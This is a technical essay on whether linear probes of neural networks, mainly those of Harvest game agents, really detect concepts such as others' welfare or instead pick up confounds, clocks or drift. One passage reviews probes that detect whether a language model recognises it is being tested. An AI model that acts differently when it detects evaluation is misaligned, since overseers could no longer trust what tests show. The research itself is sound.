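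Failed transfer shows that the original probe relied mostly on something other than W. It doesn't prove that W is absent from the network, since the second network's probe fails even though that network contains a usable signal for W. Refitting the probe tests whether any linear readout of W exists in the new data. A good refit wouldn't validate the original result, because a probe with most of its weight on the stock was mostly measuring the stock, whatever else the network contained. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because these calculations already assume an unlimited amount.

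### Transfer and refitting in text and images

Probes of language models and image classifiers have the same problem. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) lists as a limitation that probes trained on correlated labels may capture style instead of the intended concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested a case of this. Earlier work had trained probes to tell whether a language model was reading a test question or a request from a real user. Test questions tend to come in rigid formats such as multiple choice, while users write freely, so the probes could succeed by detecting format, just as a probe in Harvest could succeed by detecting the stock of apples.

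Devbunova trained a probe to distinguish tests from ordinary use, using benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts. Devbunova then tried it on two sets whose format didn't match their source: user prompts rewritten into benchmark formats, and conversational items from a dialogue test. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten user prompts as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test. On held-out prompts, the new probe classed 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts and all of the conversational items as tests.

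Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes it as having recovered a genuine context signal. The evidence seems too thin for that. The conversational test items all came from one dataset, and the user prompts, rewritten or not, all came from one collection of chats, so the second probe could have learned to recognise these sources. It also classed every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although people wrote those prompts to test models. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are stand-ins and that the study covers only one model. A refitted probe can always find a new shortcut. If a modified Harvest breaks the link between apples and rewards but keeps the link between players' positions and rewards, a refitted probe may read positions.

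The clearest cases of failed transfer followed by a successful refit come from image classifiers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds had a matching background. Accuracy was 73.8% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, but 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. When every training image had a matching background, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as networks trained without the correlation, but their final layer gave the background too much weight.

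A harder test used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a more difficult picture below. When the top picture predicted the label perfectly during training, the networks scored 0% on the worst mismatched combination. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new linear classifier to the same networks' features, using data in which the top and bottom pictures were unrelated. It identified the bottom picture with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck, unless at least a few of the networks' original training images had broken the pattern.

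They also noticed that deleting a confound can affect the result. With the top half blanked out, a network may still use the blank as evidence, because an empty square looks more like a 1 than a 0. A Harvest map with its apples removed would have the same problem, since it would look to an agent like a map where somebody had harvested all the apples.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that refitting helps because it shifts weight away from the neurons that carry the spurious feature, much as the weight on the stock falls from 0.76 to 0 in the calculation above. But refitting can only use features the network learned in training. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), a classifier learns the wanted feature well only if that feature's relation to the label is much less noisy than the spurious feature's. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it started with.

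These findings give little reason to expect a hidden welfare signal in a Harvest agent. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, the bird or the bottom picture fully determined the label, so training encouraged the network to represent it. A self-interested agent in Harvest gains nothing directly from predicting what other players earn. The image experiments show that failed transfer does not settle whether an agent has such a signal, so each agent has to be tested directly.

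### When the concept's own features would be enough

In the two-signal calculation, the probe relied on the stock because the welfare signal was noisy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that some probes use correlated features even when the concept's own features are noiseless and sufficient by themselves. They focused mainly on methods that use a probe to locate a concept in a network's activations and then remove it.

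Their lemma concerns a linear classifier that sorts examples into two classes and maximises its *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Ordinary logistic regression, the usual method for such probes, approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate. The lemma makes four assumptions:

- The network is fixed, and its features divide cleanly into those that depend on the concept and those that do not.
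- The concept features alone allow a linear boundary that classifies every training example correctly.
- Among the examples nearest to the best boundary of that kind, the other features can also separate the two classes linearly.
- The features are centred on zero, so that the boundary passes through the origin.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin probe always gives the other features some weight. The proof works by tilting the clean boundary, which uses only the concept features, slightly towards the other features. For a small tilt of angle θ, the concept features' contribution shrinks by a fraction proportional to θ², while the other features add an amount proportional to θ. The gain exceeds the loss when θ is small enough, so the nearest examples end up farther from the boundary. The remaining examples started farther away, so they stay on the correct side.

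For example, suppose we plot a feature for others' reward on the horizontal axis and a feature for apples on the vertical axis. Others are doing well in two examples, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and badly in two more, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The vertical axis separates the two classes using only the reward feature, and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from it. Tilting this boundary by 45 degrees puts all four examples at distance 1.41, the largest possible margin, so the probe gives both features equal weight. It would then misclassify a new case at (1, −2), where the others are doing well but apples are scarce.

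Over these four examples, the apple feature is uncorrelated with the class. It matches the class only for the two examples nearest the boundary, which is all the lemma requires. Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse: if the concept has a single feature, the probe uses other features *only* when they separate the nearest examples in this way.

The lemma covers the case where the network represents the concept. Kumar and colleagues tested the opposite case with artificial sentences. They trained a network to detect number words such as "fifteen". The concept was sentence length, which they varied by adding ten copies of a filler word. The network's training sentences all had the same length label, so length was of no use to it. They then trained a probe to classify length from the network's activations, and varied how often the length label agreed with the number-word label in the probe's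 data.

When the labels were uncorrelated, agreeing half the time, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance. Accuracy rose with agreement because the probe could use the number-word feature. The same pattern appeared in a language model that had learned to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the concept. Training on one value of a label doesn't guarantee that a network ignores that label, so the chance-level score of a probe refitted on uncorrelated data is better evidence that the network doesn't encode the label.

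If the network encodes only the correlated label, the best probe is right as often as the two labels agree. A probe for an absent concept could therefore reach 95% accuracy if the labels agree 95% of the time. When each label splits the data evenly, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, the same correlation that gave the reward probe an R² of 0.81 in the first calculation. In a further test where the network did represent the concept, accuracy was about 94.5% without any correlation and higher with it.

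Kumar and colleagues suggest taking the examples where the two labels disagree and comparing the probe's accuracy on them with that of a clean probe, which is trained on data where the correlated label never varies. For a reward probe, these examples are steps with many apples but low reward for the others, or the reverse. If the apple stock and the reward have a correlation of 0.9 and are both roughly normally distributed, they fall on opposite sides of their averages in about 14% of steps. Ordinary play may therefore contain enough of these steps for a first check, although in most of them at least one of the two quantities will be close to average.

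### Probes built to be wrong

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) estimated how much of a probe's accuracy could come from correlated features alone. They studied concept vectors, the directions that linear probes find for concepts such as "horse" in an image classifier. They first trained a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without, then ran it on more horse-free images until it had wrongly classed 50 of them as horses. Then they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary horse-free images. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, but the false positives contained whatever features had caused the first probe's errors.

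They repeated this for 148 kinds of object and tested how well both probes detected the real object. The standard probes averaged 81% and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

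Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The accuracy figures support this better than the similarity between the two probes does, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the first, which makes some resemblance inevitable. False positives for "horse" may also include animals that share real features with horses, not just similar backgrounds. The standard probes did capture part of the concept, since moving activations along the direction for "dog" raised the classifier's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with around 50% for most unrelated classes.

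Since accuracy can mislead, they propose three kinds of alignment measure. *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy after they replace each image's background with a random one. In these runs, the standard probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. A probe trained to match the outlines of objects, with the same weights at every position in the image, had the best hard accuracy, 61%, but scored only 73% on normal images. Like any transfer test, hard accuracy is ambiguous, because part of the drop may come from features the network encodes but the probe underweights, and part from how unusual the pasted backgrounds are.

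The *segmentation score* is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. It was 16% for the standard probe and 23% for the best one. *Augmentation robustness* measures whether a probe's output stays put when the image changes in a way that leaves the concept alone, for example when they mirror the image or turn it grey. If the change moves the activations by Δz, and v is the probe's direction with length 1, the score is

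$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\lVert\Delta z\rVert}$$

All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction in a hidden state with 128 units would score about 0.93. This is because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A researcher should therefore compare a reward probe with random directions before calling it robust.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses another check: it tests each probe on the labels of every other concept. Its two-class probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the rest, which is possible only when the concepts are unrelated in the data. In ordinary Harvest play, a perfect probe for others' reward would have a correlation of 0.9 with the stock, and a stock-only probe would have a correlation of 1. The check would therefore barely distinguish the two probes. If others'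 reward and the stock were independent in the data, the correlations would be 0 and 1.

### From labels to rewards

The central problem is the same in games. Training rewards a probe for accurate predictions, and the probe will use whatever features supply them. Some of the tests also have counterparts in games. A false positive corresponds to a step at which the probe predicts far more reward than the other agents go on to collect, perhaps because they can't reach the apples in view. A random background corresponds to a game in which stock and reward vary independently. An outline has no obvious counterpart, because the units of a recurrent hidden state don't correspond to places on the map.

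Kumar and colleagues' lemma does not apply directly to a least-squares probe, because the probe averages its errors over all the examples, whereas a maximum-margin classifier depends only on those nearest its boundary. If a network encodes others' reward exactly, as in the last row of the table, the least-squares probe puts no weight on the stock, because any weight there would add error. The problem returns if a researcher sorts rewards into "high" and "low". In the four-point example, a least-squares fit to the classes, coded as +1 and −1, gives the reward feature and the apple feature a weight of one half each, while a fit to the reward feature's actual values gives them weights of 1 and 0. Predicting the reward as a number is therefore safer than classifying it.

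Regularisation also brings the problem back. Researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights and so, like a maximum-margin classifier, favours small ones. Suppose the network encodes both S and W exactly and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. The probe gives the stock a weight of about 0.23 and W a weight of about 0.73, because splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the penalty. This does little harm, since the transferred predictions still have a correlation of 0.96 with W.

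But suppose the network encodes W just as exactly at a tenth of the scale. The probe would need large weights to use W, which the penalty discourages, so it relies almost entirely on the stock. It scores 0.81 in ordinary play, but its correlation with W after transfer is 0.03. Refitting the probe with the same penalty raises that correlation to 1. *Freeze then Train* describes a similar difficulty in classifiers, where a desired feature is harder to amplify if it makes up only a small part of the representation. Rescaling each unit to the same variance may not solve this, because a small signal can be spread over many units that mostly encode other things.

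*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold for detecting harmful requests, set on one dataset, doesn't transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A reward probe has no threshold, but its constant term can also fail to transfer. If everyone earns more in the new environment and each prediction is too low by two standard deviations of the reward, R² is −3 even though the predictions otherwise match W exactly. Reporting the correlation alongside R² distinguishes this error from a loss of information.

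A perfect probe could score 100% at detecting a horse in an image, but not at predicting the other players' return-to-go, which depends partly on where apples happen to regrow and on what every player does next. If chance after the present step accounts for 30% of the variation in return-to-go, no probe can score above 0.70, however well the network represents the others' prospects. A low refit score should therefore be compared with the score a good forecaster could achieve from the same position.

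Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could change the background behind a horse without changing whether the image contained a horse. In Harvest, removing apples also changes what the other players can earn, so the researcher has to alter the rules or the payoffs to make the resource and the rewards vary independently.

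## Can the passage of time alone make a probe succeed?

A probe for others' rewards can score well even on a network that represents neither apples nor players. Others' cumulative reward rises during an episode and their return-to-go falls, so a network that only counts steps already contains much of what a probe needs to predict either one. A probe can also score well because hidden states and rewards both tend to change slowly, and two slowly changing series often match by chance. These two problems need different remedies because only the shared trend recurs in every episode.

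### How a network can count steps

At each step, an LSTM memory cell keeps a fraction f of its old value and adds something new. If f is 1 and the cell adds the same small amount every time, its value is a step count. If f is slightly below 1, the value rises quickly at first and then levels off. Over a 1,000-step episode, this value's correlation with the step number is 0.99 when f is 0.999 and 0.69 when f is 0.99. A linear probe can combine several cells with different values of f into something closer to a straight line. The LSTM compresses and rescales the cell values before they reach the hidden state, which would usually distort the count but not destroy it.

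A network's hidden state can encode elapsed time without being trained to. Researchers usually reset the hidden state at the start of an episode, so any slow drift away from the starting values indicates how much time has passed. In Harvest, even an agent without memory could estimate the time if its group strips the map, because fewer apples are left as the episode goes on.

Most direct evidence about internal clocks comes from agents whose tasks required them to track time. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) studied agents that had to act on the time between two events. *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) trained separate agents to mark off intervals of two, three, four or five video frames and analysed their activations. These intervals are much shorter than a Harvest episode, and Harvest doesn't reward timing directly.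 A researcher should therefore check for a clock in Harvest agents by fitting a probe for the step number.

### How much a clock explains

Suppose the other players earn an average of r per step, and r stays constant within each 1,000-step episode. Across episodes, r has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.02, so the others finish with about 100 apples each, give or take 20. Their cumulative reward at step t is C = rt. The step number has a variance of about 83,333 (1,000²/12), and its square averages about 333,333 (1,000²/3). Because r and t are independent,

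$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = 0.10^2\,\mathrm{Var}(t) + 0.02^2\,E[t^2] \approx 833 + 133 = 967$$

with the total rounded after adding. The 833 comes from the average path, 0.10t, which a clock predicts exactly. The 133 comes from the spread of episodes around that path. Elapsed time alone therefore explains 833/967, or about 86%, of the variance in cumulative reward. It explains the same share of return-to-go, r(1,000 − t), which follows the same path backwards. It explains none of the variance in current reward, although it would if the group exhausted the apples around the same step in every episode.

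If c is the standard deviation of r divided by its mean, the clock's share is 1/(1 + 4c²). Here c is 0.2. If c were 0.5, the share would fall to 50%, so the clock explains more when episodes are more alike.

A network with no clock that encodes r exactly can distinguish episodes in which the others do well from those in which they do badly, which is much closer to what the researcher wants to know. But the best probe of this network predicts 500r, which has a variance of only 100, so the probe's R² is about 0.10. Ranking networks by R² on cumulative reward would put the clock far above this one.

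### A thousand steps, ten samples

In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule called chance matches "nonsense correlations". His example, described in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020), was the correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. More recently, *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) reported that roughly 70% of about 40,000 recorded mouse neurons had a significant correlation with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum at the time of the recording. About 35% still did after a strict correction for the number of tests.

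The usual significance test treats every time point as a fresh observation. In a slowly changing series, each point mostly repeats the one before. The lag-one autocorrelation, ρ, is the correlation between a series and the same series one step later. At ρ = 0.99, a deviation from the average takes about 69 steps to halve. A standard approximation, which *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses for weather data, converts n time points into an effective number of independent samples:

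$$N_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1-0.9801}{1+0.9801} \approx 10$$

For two independent series, each with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99, 1,000 steps therefore provide about as much evidence on their correlation as 10 independent samples would. Chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.06 about 5% of the time with 1,000 independent samples, but beyond ±0.63 equally often with 10.

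The formula depends on the product of the two autocorrelations, so one fast-changing series is enough to avoid the problem. If others' current reward hardly depends on the step before, nearly all 1,000 steps count as independent samples. If the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.95 for their smoothed reward and 0.99 for a hidden unit, the effective number is about 31. The formula assumes that both series fluctuate around a fixed level, so it doesn't cover raw cumulative reward, which only rises. *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity* adds that a closely related correction is accurate only when the true correlation is zero. Such formulas are therefore better for judging how large a chance correlation could be than for putting error bars on a real one.

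A probe makes the problem worse because it can combine many units. Harris simulated 10 slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. A standard regression test found a significant relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations. A probe on a 128-unit hidden state has far more weights than ten effective samples can constrain.

### Why random splits leak

Testing on held-out data won't catch this kind of overfitting if the researcher assigns individual time steps to the training and test sets at random. With a tenth of the steps in the test set, 99% of test steps have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The hidden state barely changes between neighbouring steps, and another player's cumulative reward usually changes by at most one apple, so the probe has usually trained on nearly the same input and answer.

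Harris measured how often unrelated neurons appeared to improve held-out predictions when the training and test points came from the same session. One behavioural variable switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, and the other drifted in the same way as the neurons.

| How Harris split the time points | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
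| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into ten consecutive blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Training on earlier blocks, testing on later ones | 1% | 61% |

Leaving out consecutive blocks helps less than one might expect, because a slow drift can outlast a block.

Pooling many episodes doesn't solve the problem if time steps are still split randomly between training and test sets. Suppose a hidden state contains a clock and traces of how each episode began. These traces stay fixed throughout the episode and are unrelated to anyone's reward. With 50 episodes and 128 units, a linear probe could use them to memorise each episode's average reward. On randomly chosen test steps from the same 50 episodes, its R² would rise from 0.86 with the clock alone to 0.97, the same as if the network encoded r. The memorised averages would not help the probe predict reward in new episodes.

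### The neurons that seemed to encode value

Neuroscientists have argued over this problem in a closely related setting. An animal that repeatedly chooses between two actions may keep an estimate of the reward to expect from each, called an action value. Researchers looked for neurons whose firing was significantly correlated with exactly one of the two action values. They reported that 12% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, had a significant correlation with an action value.

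Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tried the method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. They paired these neurons with action values from separately simulated choice sessions, so the neurons could not have encoded those values. The method still classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have given just under 10%. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so at that amount of drift, passing the test was no evidence that a neuron encoded one.

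Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein again used action values from simulated sessions unrelated to the recordings. The method classed 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43% from rats' basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Doubling the number of blocks in the simulated task didn't lower the error rate. For randomly drifting neurons, more trials should raise it, because the significance threshold falls with the number of trials but the chance correlations don't shrink to match. Two earlier studies tried to correct for drift, one by shuffling firing within blocks of trials and the other by adding the neuron's previous firing to the regression, but neither correction removed all of it.

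Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. A neuron counts as encoding action values only if its own session's values fit unusually well. In the basal ganglia recordings, the standard analysis had classed 32% of neurons as encoding action values, and this test left 3.6%. Two tests at the 1% level would produce about 2% by chance. The result removed most of the evidence for the signal but doesn't prove that it was absent, since the test found only 29% of simulated neurons that really encoded an action value.

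Their second objection doesn't involve drift. They simulated an animal that learned which action to prefer without computing action values, and neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing an action. The standard method classed 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons, because the choice probability is correlated with both values. Reading others' rewards from a network that encodes the stock of apples poses the same problem, and comparing sessions doesn't remove it.

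Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*. They reanalysed recordings from their own earlier experiments, including 383 sessions with 27 rats. Swapping sessions lowered the share of action-value neurons, but the share stayed above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that the swap was too strict for their task. The better side changed at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths, so action values from two different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. Values from another session could therefore fit a neuron's activity almost as well as values from its own session.

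Shin and colleagues preferred to compare each neuron with artificial versions of its own record, made by splitting the record into waves of different frequencies and shifting the waves at random. This preserves the balance of slow and fast variation. The method gave about 5% false positives in their simulations, which is the intended rate, but far too many in Harris's. This is probably because the signals drifted in different ways. In Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons, a fluctuation halved in about three trials, while Harris's signals could shift once or twice in a whole session and stay at the new level. Rewards that accumulate over a whole episode are closer to Harris's case, so this method looks unsafe for a reward probe.

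On the second objection, Shin and colleagues found that most neurons related to an action value also responded to the sum of the two values, the difference between them, or both. So the reply supports a real action-value signal in their recordings, though it is mixed with these other signals. Researchers still report action values in the striatum. For instance, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes them in a subset of neurons in mice.

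### Split by whole episode

For a reward probe, the simplest precaution is to put all the steps of an episode in either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring training steps and memorised episode averages then can't help the probe predict the test steps. Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment, rather than across the moments of one session. Probing studies can meet this standard more easily than many brain-recording studies, because every episode has the same 128 units and a single set of weights has to work in all of them.

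The researcher should also calculate uncertainty over episodes, because the 20 test episodes in the worked example give 20,000 rows of data but only 20 independent values of r.

Splitting the data by episode does not stop a probe from relying on elapsed time. The step count predicts the target just as well in new episodes, so a probe on the network that encodes only time still has an R² of 0.86.

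### Swap the rewards between episodes

The swap between sessions carries over to games, and here it catches clocks as well as chance matches:

1. Record activations and others' rewards over many episodes of equal length, with the same agents and map.
2. Fit the probe on some episodes and score it on the rest.
3. Within each of these two sets, pair every episode's activations with the rewards from another episode, keeping the steps in order. Refit the probe and score it again.
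4. Repeat the swap many times with different random pairings, and count how often a swapped score is at least as high as the real one.

The swapped scores form a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the activations contained nothing specific to their own episode. A clock-only network scores 0.86 whether its activations are paired with rewards from their own episode or from another. Keeping the steps in order matters because shuffling rewards separately within each time step would preserve how rewards depend on time but destroy the slow drifts that cause chance matches. Harris puts the minimum at five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways, and a simulated game can easily supply hundreds of episodes.

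If the real score is higher than the swapped ones, the network carries some information about its own episode. That information could be about the apple stock, which moves with the rewards in the same episode but not with those in another. If the data mix greedy and restrained groups, it could be about the kind of group, so swaps should stay within one population. It could also be about the agent's own plans, because an agent that is about to strip a patch in Harvest will lower what everyone else earns there. Others' rewards therefore depend on what the agent did earlier, as stimuli often do in neuroscience experiments, and *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) points out that this dependence rules out simple randomisation tests.

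The test can miss real signals too. If a Cleanup group follows much the same routine in every episode, another episode's rewards will fit almost as well as the correct episode's rewards, as in Shin and colleagues' task.

### Compare with a clock, or subtract it

A clock-only predictor is a direct baseline. For each step number, it predicts the target's average at that step over the training episodes. This works better than fitting a straight line to time, because rewards in Harvest and Cleanup often speed up or slow down. If the clock explains 86% of the target's variance and a probe explains 90%, the probe has explained just over a quarter of the variance that the clock left unexplained.

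Comparing the two scores can be unfair to a network without a clock. The network that encodes only r scores 0.10, far below the clock, although it holds exactly the information the clock lacks. It is better to fit one predictor on time alone and another on time and activations together, and to report the gain from adding the activations.

The researcher can instead remove the effect of time from the target by subtracting its average at each time step, again calculated from the training episodes. In the worked example, the new target is (r − 0.10)t, which measures how far the others are ahead of or behind the usual total. Time explains none of its variance, and a linear readout of r explains 75%. Subtracting a line fitted separately to each episode would be a mistake, because cumulative reward in this example is a straight line within each episode and nothing would remain to predict.

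The table gives the scores that a linear probe would reach in the worked example with plenty of episodes, split by whole episode.

| What the network encodes | R², cumulative reward | R², swapped rewards | Gain over time alone | R², reward relative to the step's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Others' earning rate only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

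The target changes just as slowly after the average is subtracted. In an episode with a high r, others are ahead of the average at every step, so its 1,000 steps still provide only one piece of evidence about r. The deviations also grow with time, and the second half of the episode accounts for 87.5% of their variance. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation at that step would give early and late steps equal weight.

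Comparing a probe with a clock, or subtracting the clock's prediction, doesn't separate others' rewards from the resource. The "earning rate" in the table could just as well measure how rich the map is. Episodes also run at different speeds, so the last patch in Harvest might die at step 400 in one episode and at step 600 in another. At step 500, the clock predicts the same average return-to-go for both, but the others' actual return-to-go is zero in the first and may be well above zero in the second. A network that only registers whether any apples are left would predict that difference.

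## What do control tasks and selectivity rule out, and what do they miss?

A clock is one baseline for a probe's score. Researchers who study language models often use another, called a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on made-up labels. The score on those labels shows how much a probe can learn by itself. Whether a control task can also reveal that a probe merely reads the apple stock depends on how the researcher makes up the labels.

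### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. They assigned a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" was assigned the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the data counted as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

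They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results, in percent, for activations from ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

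The 1,000-unit probe was barely more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They argue that researchers who want to know how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe available. But they prove, under a mild assumption, that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Similarly, a game-playing network that stored its past views would contain all the information in those views. A welfare probe needs to show which information the network has made easy to read, and Pimentel and colleagues accept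 that nobody has defined ease of reading well.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that selectivity and the measure Pimentel and colleagues prefer have very similar errors if both use the same loss. But the paper found rank correlations across probes of only 0.09 to 0.16 between that measure and selectivity based on accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments also show that selectivity can miss a probe's reliance on word identity. In English, vectors that represent a word without its sentence removed 89% of the uncertainty about its part of speech. Activations from the language model BERT, which also depend on the sentence, removed 94%. A probe can therefore do well at this task mostly by identifying the word. Hewitt and Liang used different networks and datasets, but their linear probe could have relied mainly on the word's identity and still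 had a selectivity of 26.

### Does the control score measure only the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that using random labels to compare probing methods can rank them in the wrong order. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that adds trained vectors in front of a sentence so that the language model itself outputs the part of speech. They tested all three on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

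| Method | Part of speech, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Selectivity | Part of speech, reset copy | Random tags, reset copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the worst method by selectivity on GPT-2. But on the reset copy, it did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that a score on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, resetting the network wouldn't change the score, yet all three scores fell.

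There doesn't seem to be a direct published reply, but Hewitt and Liang's paper already contains part of one. Their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, and they attributed the difference to word identity being harder to read from the second layer. So they treated the control score as depending on the network, even though they write in the abstract that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is also imperfect, because the trained vectors may work by modifying GPT-2's internal computation, which an external probe can't do.

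The objection still matters when comparing agents. If one Harvest agent has lower selectivity than another, this may only be because its network makes the random labels easier for the probe to memorise.

Random labels remain standard practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting them and interprets high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. The survey also warns that a probe may succeed by detecting features that merely correlate with the property. The warning seems right, and high selectivity doesn't rule out that possibility. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that considers a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, but this doesn't rule it out either, because a probe that just scales an apple count is about as simple as a probe can get.

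### Random labels in Harvest

To apply the method to Harvest, the researcher sorts moments of play into groups. Ten levels of apple stock, ten periods of the episode and four arrangements of the other players would give 400 groups. Each group takes the place of a distinct word. The researcher draws one random reward for each group and assigns it to every moment in that group.

Suppose for simplicity that the cells are ten equally common levels of stock. In the earlier calculation, where the stock had a correlation of 0.9 with the others' reward W, a linear probe on the stock-only network scored 0.81. On the random rewards, the probe fits a straight line to ten unrelated values, which on average explains 1/9 of their variation. Its selectivity is 0.81 − 0.11 = 0.70, which is high even though the probe reads only the apple stock.

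If the activations vary in p independent directions across K equally common cells, a linear probe explains an average of at most p/(K − 1) of the variation in random labels. With 128 units and 400 cells, this limit is 0.32. Any linear probe that scores 0.81 on the real rewards will therefore have an average selectivity of at least 0.49, regardless of what information it uses.

The control fails because the confound is the relation between the cell and the reward, and random labels destroy that relation. Real rewards mostly rise or fall smoothly with the stock, so a line can fit them but not random labels.

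A very flexible probe on the same network could act as a lookup table. It would score close to 1 on the random labels, because each cell has a single label, but only 0.81 on the real rewards, which vary within cells. Its selectivity would be −0.19. Both probes use the same network, so the gap in selectivity between 0.70 and −0.19 comes entirely from the probe.

Random labels do help when the probe itself may have computed the players' welfare. A probe with a hidden layer could learn the hump-shaped relation between apples and sustainable reward, which a linear probe mostly misses, and score close to 1 on a network that only counts apples. A high score on random labels would be a sign that the probe, not the network, may have derived sustainable reward from the count.

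### Shuffling real rewards within a cell

A control for the confound has to keep the relation between cell and reward, and break only the relation between the network and whatever the cell leaves unexplained:

1. Sort the moments into cells.
2. Within each cell, shuffle the real rewards among the moments, separately for the training and test episodes.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled rewards and score it on the shuffled test rewards.
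4. Repeat with new shuffles, and subtract the average score from the score on the real rewards.

If the cells explain 81% of the variance in reward, a probe that reads only the cell scores 0.81 on both the real and the shuffled rewards, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that scores 0.90 on the real rewards and 0.81 on the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.09. The maximum is 0.19, so this probe explains 47% of the variance that the cells don't.

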